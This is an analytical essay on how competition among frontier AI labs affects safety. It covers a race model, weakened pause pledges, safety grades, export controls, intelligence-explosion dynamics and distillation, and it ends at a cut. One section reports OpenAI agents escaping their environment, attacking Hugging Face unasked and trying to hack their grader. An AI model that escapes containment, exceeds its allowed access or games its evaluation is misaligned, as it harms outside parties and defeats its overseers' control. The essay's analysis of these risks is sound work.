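In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own speed. It could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise capability research to 75 percent of compute, since speed is less dangerous when safety is better, and takeoff would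 shorten to about 16 months. Under a common rule with the same safety work, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. Gan doesn't model the monitoring itself, so the accord could reduce the danger more than these figures suggest if audits caught a dangerous model in time.

Full publication would slow the labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. A lab that worked harder would bring superintelligence closer for everyone, and would get a third of the benefit and a third of the harm. The labs would therefore choose the same pace they would choose jointly, devoting an average of 0.06 percent of compute to research.

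Real open-source releases fall far short of this. A lab can use some findings for months before publishing them and withhold others. Foreign rivals can also read what it publishes, which Gan leaves out. Gan also assumes that sharing doesn't reduce duplicated effort. If labs learned faster by reading one another's work, publication would weaken their motive to hurry but make each hour of research more productive.

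### Which results survive other inputs

How much time competition takes away depends most on the assumed danger. This table shows how long takeoff lasts under Gan's equations for three levels of risk at full speed, which is the chance of catastrophe when labs put half their compute into capability research.

| Risk at full speed | Labs racing | Common rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 months | 69 months | 51 months |
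| 25% | 18 months | 48 months | 30 months |
| 5% | 15 months | 22 months | 8 months |

If the risk is low, waiting adds little safety, and labs would go fairly fast even under a common rule. The contest also matters less. At a risk of 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, but the average over both orders of removal is 44 percent, so the hazard that labs impose on one another becomes the larger cause. Below about 11.8 percent, the model can't reproduce its own starting point, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI in general. But someone who puts the risk of takeoff that low should not blame the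 prize for the speed of the race.

The length of takeoff makes less difference. If full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends it to 84 months, and removing the contest still closes most of the gap in risk. Across the single changes that Gan tests, removing the contest first closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap.

But the model also fails to fit when full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more of that danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their compute into research would do better by either nearly stopping or racing flat out, so no strength of contest makes half a stable choice. If Gan instead keeps the contest as strong as in the main scenario, the labs race flat out and finish in seven months, whereas under the common rule they would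 take 63.

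## Has competition weakened safety at the companies?

Competition has weakened the companies' safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, citing its competitors as part of the reason. It is much harder to show that competition has weakened safety practices, because outsiders rarely see how thoroughly a company tested a model and never see what it would have done without rivals.

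### Promises not to race

OpenAI made the best-known promise in its 2018 Charter, out of concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

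OpenAI hasn't withdrawn this promise. The Charter was still on its website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, lists the clause among the commitments that survived it. But when Altman (2026) restated the company's commitments in *Our principles* in April, he didn't mention the clause. He wrote that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment than stopping to help a rival.

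The clause is unlikely to bind OpenAI. It suits a race that another company is clearly winning, and while Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, OpenAI can say that no rival is about to get there first. OpenAI also decides which rivals count as safety-conscious.

Anthropic's promise was more specific. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

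Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026). An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

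The pledge may also have been about to become harder to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a written analysis of the risks, not a pause, and Anthropic published an analysis anyway. But the difficulty of ruling this out suggested that more demanding thresholds might not be far off. A company without rivals might also have regretted the pledge at that point, although a pause would have harmed it much less.

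Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred an open admission to the company silently breaking its commitments later.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It would then delay until its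 own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. METR's finding that capability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before is close to this second condition, so the definition could soon matter.

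Neither promise would have much effect in the present race. One depends on Anthropic having clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, which it could hardly have had when OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after its release. The other lapses if a single close rival is careless. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Anthropic has promised to give up its lead for the sake of safety, but not to fall behind its rivals.

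### Permission to follow a careless rival

A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that covers its most dangerous models, lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

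Google has a similar rule with fewer conditions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If those models are as capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google doesn't have to disclose when it uses this reasoning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

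The argument about marginal risk is sound for some dangers. If a skilled attacker can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a refusal from Google's model makes little difference. But many people who might misuse AI will use the model they already have rather than search for the least protected one, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could add a great deal of risk by copying the weaker safeguards of a rival with few users. Google also lets itself treat its defences against theft as adequate if they match those on comparable models. If every company used that test, they could all pass with equally poor security.

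Meta's framework has become looser in one place and stricter in another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the old version as saying "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta announced the replacement, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The same sentence in the new framework omits those words. But a model met the old thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a rival's model that offered the same help could have kept Meta's below them. The new test is whether the model would "substantially contribute", and Meta says it would develop or deploy such a model once it had validated safeguards. Meta also compares each model with similar ones from other companies,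 but the stated purpose is to anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards.

xAI has less to relax. METR found that its policy contained conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no procedure at xAI connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The institute also found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published no framework at all, and METR's twelve companies include no Chinese developer. Chinese companies do have to follow their government's rules, which the institute credits for much of Alibaba's and Zhipu's ratings.

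### The safety grades

For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
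| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | – | F | F |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had been graded before and rose only for Meta. Some of the decline may come from the index's new indicators for safety incidents and military use.

The grades don't show that a close race makes companies careless. Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest competitors at the front, and they have the two highest scores. The failing companies are all further back. They might be skipping safety work to catch up, which would be an effect of competition, but they might also have less money or care less about safety. Leaders of Mistral, for example, have at times dismissed the most extreme risks.

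The method also favours companies that publish a lot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public documents and that four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build their own safety controls. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given everyone higher marks, but it would still have had to weigh the changes to companies' safety pledges. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some make their restraint depend on what competitors do.

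### Testing time

The evidence on testing time is much weaker than the claims about it. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from rivals could explain the change, but so could better tools, since OpenAI had moved towards automated tests backed by in-depth reviews.

Less frequent testing can be more careful. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It said that the shorter interval had led its teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. The change also helps a company trying to move quickly, but the explanation is plausible, and the policy does not link the change to a competitor.

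OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is better documented. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 7 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Disclosing this so quickly suggests that OpenAI cared about more than speed. But it released Astra in early September, less than a month later, and the dates alone don't show whether it had enough time to prepare the safeguards.

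### A resignation and the July attack

When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but he also thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

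Coxon's resignation is good evidence that someone inside Anthropic thought competition was driving it too fast. He and Hubinger had a much better view of the company than outsiders, but their posts don't identify a particular test or safeguard that it cut because of OpenAI, so they don't settle whether rivalry changed its safety work. Other employees have made a similar case for slowing down.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment the company was running them in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and that they also tried to hack the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

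The incident shows a serious failure of control, but it doesn't show that competition caused it. A company with no rivals could also train agents that put too much weight on their scores and run them in an environment they can escape from. Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Their common cause might be commercial pressure, or it might be that nobody yet knows how to train such agents reliably. A record of OpenAI rejecting stronger isolation because it would delay a launch, for example, would be evidence that competition contributed.

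OpenAI's response to the attack is evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no company slows down if a rival could benefit. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development even though Anthropic was close enough to benefit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But the pause was partial, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks.

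Companies can also resist safety measures for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A law that applied to every large developer would also burden OpenAI's American competitors, so fear of falling behind them is a poor explanation for opposing it. OpenAI might instead worry about Chinese developers or dislike the cost and scrutiny.

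### Models held back

Anthropic gave up sales in 2026 when it restricted access to Claude Mythos. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. It also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

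These decisions suggest that competition doesn't always override caution. Later restrictions are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Withholding a model from customers also needn't slow the race to superintelligence, since the developer can keep using it for research. For dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google's framework requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level for external release, but not for internal use or further development. Restricting Mythos protected the public from misuse at a commercial cost, but it didn't necessarily delay Anthropic's next model.

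### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. His "race to the top" means adopting a responsible practice, succeeding with it, and giving rivals a reason to copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

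The mechanism is believable because companies compete fiercely for researchers. Meta's offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars show how much a few of them can matter. But Amodei doesn't say which practices spread this way, and a rival may show interest in a practice without adopting it. Recruits, like customers, can't reward safety work they don't know about, and a rival may find it cheaper to offer more pay than to delay a model.

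Safety frameworks are the best public example of a practice that spread. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. But governments deserve much of the credit. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the European Union and California have since added legal requirements.

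A company that expects others to copy its best practices should also expect some of them to follow when it weakens its commitments. Meta removed its promise to "stop development" six weeks after Anthropic dropped its own pledge, though Meta didn't cite Anthropic and the timing could be a coincidence.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He expects the company to revise its safety proposals whenever they get in its way, and sees little value in monitoring that the government doesn't enforce. The end of the pause pledge supports his prediction, while the restrictions on Mythos and the lost Pentagon contract count against it. But Anthropic made the decision itself in all three cases, which supports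 Karpf's case for enforcement.

A more basic objection is that a careful company near the front makes everyone else go faster. Its products show rivals what is possible, its revenue attracts more investment to the field, and its releases push competitors to respond. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

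In Gan's model, a third racing lab adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Just to offset that, a careful newcomer would have to persuade the whole industry to increase the share of compute it devotes to safety research about fivefold. These numbers are illustrative. Also, if Anthropic didn't exist, its researchers might have worked for the other two labs instead.

Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore stay slightly behind the frontier and keep some of its influence while doing less to speed up the field. Instead, in November it released a model that beat the previous record by five points.

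## What could widen the leader's lead?

Anthropic's five-point lead in November 2026 lasted eight days. A lead that short could matter much more once AI does most AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next and the leader would get the faster research first. Chips, money and secrecy could also help a leader widen its lead.

### How a six-month lead can grow

Suppose AI ability doubles every year and a follower reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader is then always about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as capable as the follower.

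If growth accelerates, the ratio rises. Take a leader whose ability after *t* months is

*A*(*t*) = 24 / (24 − *t*).

This leader takes 12 months to double its ability the first time, six months the second time and three months the third. A follower six months behind on the same path has an ability of 24 / (30 − *t*).

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
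| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

The follower stays six months behind, but the leader achieves more and more in six months. Ability has no natural unit, and Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Here, *A* is easiest to understand as the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed set of chips. In month 23, the leader gets seven times as much research out of each chip as the follower. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

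The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the curve becomes infinite in month 24 and physical limits would stop any real process before then. If the leader hit such a limit in month 23, a follower still on the same path would hit it in month 29, and the gap would disappear.

The curve is also very steep, because each doubling of ability makes progress four times as fast. In the standard economic model of research that Ord examines, progress can't speed up quite that much, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest ideas are found first. A milder curve with the same starting speed is (48 / (48 − *t*))², on which a doubling of ability makes progress 2.8 times as fast. On that curve, the leader is only 1.5 times as capable as the follower in month 23, and the ratio doesn't reach 4 until month 42. Ord thinks models of this kind may understate what is possible,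 because they count only gains in efficiency, while AI could also become more intelligent.

### Would automated research accelerate?

Ideas usually get harder to find. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

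Unlike discoveries in drug research, discoveries in AI research can enlarge the field's own workforce. If a discovery halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Economists use a number, *r*, to compare how fast this workforce grows with how fast the problems get harder. When the total research effort so far doubles, the AI workforce doubles *r* times. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

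*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the paper, have firsthand knowledge of the work but also a stake in how people see it. Other co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of AI who have long warned about its dangers.

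AI hasn't fully automated research, and the tasks still left to people could slow the whole process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore models two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per chip on those tasks. A very efficient AI still has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't, while an inefficient AI that can do every task would run in too few copies to do much research. Both kinds of progress need a return above 1 for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

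Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

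In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether such an acceleration has already begun. They calculate that for it to sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, because AI can speed up research even if the acceleration can't sustain itself.

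### Experiments and waiting time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Even a million AI researchers won't achieve much if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace extra compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, thinking replaces compute easily, so an intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, thinking hardly replaces compute at all. Researchers already use small experiments to predict some results at large scale, which supports the first answer, but nobody has shown how far they can extend such predictions.

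Experiments also take time. Ord calls the time needed to get from one AI to its improved successor the "generation time". If it can't shrink towards zero, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. But a fixed generation time still allows growth faster than any exponential, so the lead could still widen.

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation takes three months, a follower six months behind is two generations behind. If each generation also doubles AI's ability, the leader is four times as capable. If the generation time fell to one month, the same follower would be six generations behind, and the leader would be 64 times as capable. Companies can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far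 this can go.

### How much acceleration a leader needs

Thorstad's criticism is strongest against the idea that AI will keep accelerating until it is thousands of times more intelligent than people, but a leader needs much less than that to pull away. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Suppose AI research became ten times as fast at the leading company six months before it did at the follower. If ability had been doubling every year, the leader's would now double about every five weeks, and its advantage would grow from 1.4 times to 32 times before the follower's research sped up.

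Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, likewise separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. The weak version is also more useful for judging whether a leader would pull away, because diminishing returns might end an acceleration after a year, but a six-month lead could already be enormous by then.

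Experts still disagree about how likely even a moderate acceleration in AI progress is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years to 2024. The forecasters gave this an 18 percent chance in scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects.

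AI progress might also speed up in only some abilities. AI can quickly test whether a change to a program makes it run faster, but it may have to wait months to learn whether a drug works. A company could therefore move far ahead in programming and mathematics while its rivals stayed close in biology.

Who benefits depends on which part of the process accelerates. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps make more chips. Rendall and colleagues describe the same three. The software loop can run inside a single company, which needn't share the results. The other two depend on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which sell to several AI developers. Better chips would therefore do less than better software to widen a gap between Anthropic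 and OpenAI, but they could widen the gap between the United States and China if China couldn't buy them.

### The advantage of owning more chips

Chips become more valuable as AI gets better at research. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can match expert researchers and costs as much to run as it does today, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. The leading companies now employ only thousands. A country's share of the world's chips would then largely determine its share of the world's AI researchers.

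By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This percentage would fall even if Huawei's output grew, as long as Nvidia's grew faster.

Such figures are rough. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made around a hundred times as many. Together those numbers put China's output at about a quarter of one percent of the American total. Five months later, a paper from Anthropic, where Chhabra is head of national security, gave Huawei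 alone a share 16 times larger. The figures refer to different years, and the later one counts only Nvidia on the American side, but that hardly explains the difference.

More chips also haven't widened the lead as much as one might expect. Under Gan's rule, doubling the speed of research takes four times the research compute. A country with a seventh of America's compute would therefore work a little over a third as fast and fall seven or eight months further behind every year. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shown no such trend. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies copy American models and get around the restrictions on chips. Another reason may be that American companies divide their compute among several competing research programmes and hundreds of millions of users, so no American laboratory has seven times the research compute of its Chinese rivals.

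### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The equipment restrictions may matter more in the long run. To make the most advanced chips in large numbers, a factory needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't legally sell them to China. Anthropic says China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

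Controls on chips have large gaps. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese company can rent banned chips in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in South-East Asia.

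Washington has also relaxed its rules on chip sales to China. On December 2, 2025, Chhabra urged senators not to allow sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than its Blackwell series. Six days later, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and prevents Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is still growing. In the second, the government leaves these gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

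On the growth curve above, a 12-month lead would make the leader 13 times as capable as the follower in month 23, and a 24-month lead would make it 25 times as capable. If research accelerates, the difference between Anthropic's scenarios could therefore be far larger than one would expect from the number of months.

Anthropic doesn't derive its figure of 12 to 24 months from a model. The largest gap in Epoch AI's series was 14 months, early in the race. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America strengthened the restrictions. That isn't dramatically more than the present ratio of seven to one, although the two ratios measure different things. Most of the extra lead would probably have to come from stopping distillation, which may be harder than stopping a shipment of servers.

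Anthropic also has a financial interest in the policies it recommends, which would weaken competitors that sell similar models for much less and might leave more American chips for American buyers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because the controls reduce its sales. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to look for independent evidence.

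The main objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse. Huawei then gets revenue, feedback from demanding customers, and programmers who learn to write software for its chips. Controls could therefore widen the American lead for several years but later help China close it.

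Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls began, and that Chinese manufacturers remain far behind. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Both points are reasonable, but the first doesn't fully answer the objection, because the government money that builds factories can't easily make Alibaba choose a worse chip when a better one is for sale.

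Which side is right depends largely on timing. If AI automates its own research by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 may come too late to matter, and the controls will have worked. If progress is slower, the United States may have given Huawei a protected market in exchange for a temporary lead. China would then also have an advantage in electricity. Chhabra reports that it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Once China had enough chips, electricity could become the main constraint on American developers.

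Anthropic argues that a large lead would also make companies feel less pressure to release models without proper safety work. This is true of pressure from China, but export controls don't widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on the gap to its closest rival, whichever country that rival is in.

### Reinvested revenue and unreleased models

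A better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy chips for the next model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, and the company says Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital to keep up. But if one company keeps earning three times as much as another and both spend half of it on research, the first will keep spending three times as much. Reinvestment raises that ratio only if being ahead also brings the leader a growing share of the market.

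That has happened only to a limited extent so far, because customers can switch quickly and Google and Meta can rely on advertising revenue. Revenue probably separates the leaders more from start-ups and Chinese companies than from one another.

Keeping the best model for internal research can also widen a lead. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Rivals cannot use an unreleased model or train on its outputs.

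If a follower is six months behind the best public model, and the leader has a private model another three months ahead, then on the growth curve the leader in month 18 is 2.5 times as capable as the follower, instead of twice. Outsiders would see only part of this gap, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

A company that keeps a model private gives up sales that would have helped pay for more chips. Google and Meta could afford this for longer than Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to persuade investors to fund an unreleased model.

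## How do followers catch up?

Rivals can avoid repeating some of a leader's work by training on its models' answers, reading its papers, hiring its researchers, building on models that anyone can download, or stealing what they can't get legally. Each is usually cheaper than making the discovery independently, which helps explain how Chinese developers stay within months of American ones with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

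### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is one, and people comparing its answers with the full GPT-5's preferred the full model only about 56 percent of the time.

Distillation seems to transfer skill at one kind of problem to a small model much more easily than it transfers broad knowledge. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's small Qwen models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent and the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the small model scored 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent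 expected from guessing.

Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks. If the reduction were threefold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could perform as if it had three tenths, which would help a lot but not close the gap.

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on how much rivals distill. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during this period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Followers can therefore start learning from a leader's new model almost as soon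 as it is released.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. He used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training Olmo 3, an open American model, so he thinks the data could make a real difference. He calls DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, negligible. That may be too dismissive, since it is almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the small Qwen models and might be enough to teach one narrow skill.

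Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts. In *How distillation is used today*, he sees its main use as getting started in a new field, such as a type of physics problem on which American models are far ahead. Developers then spend a long time filtering data and training the model further. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

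### The accusations against six companies

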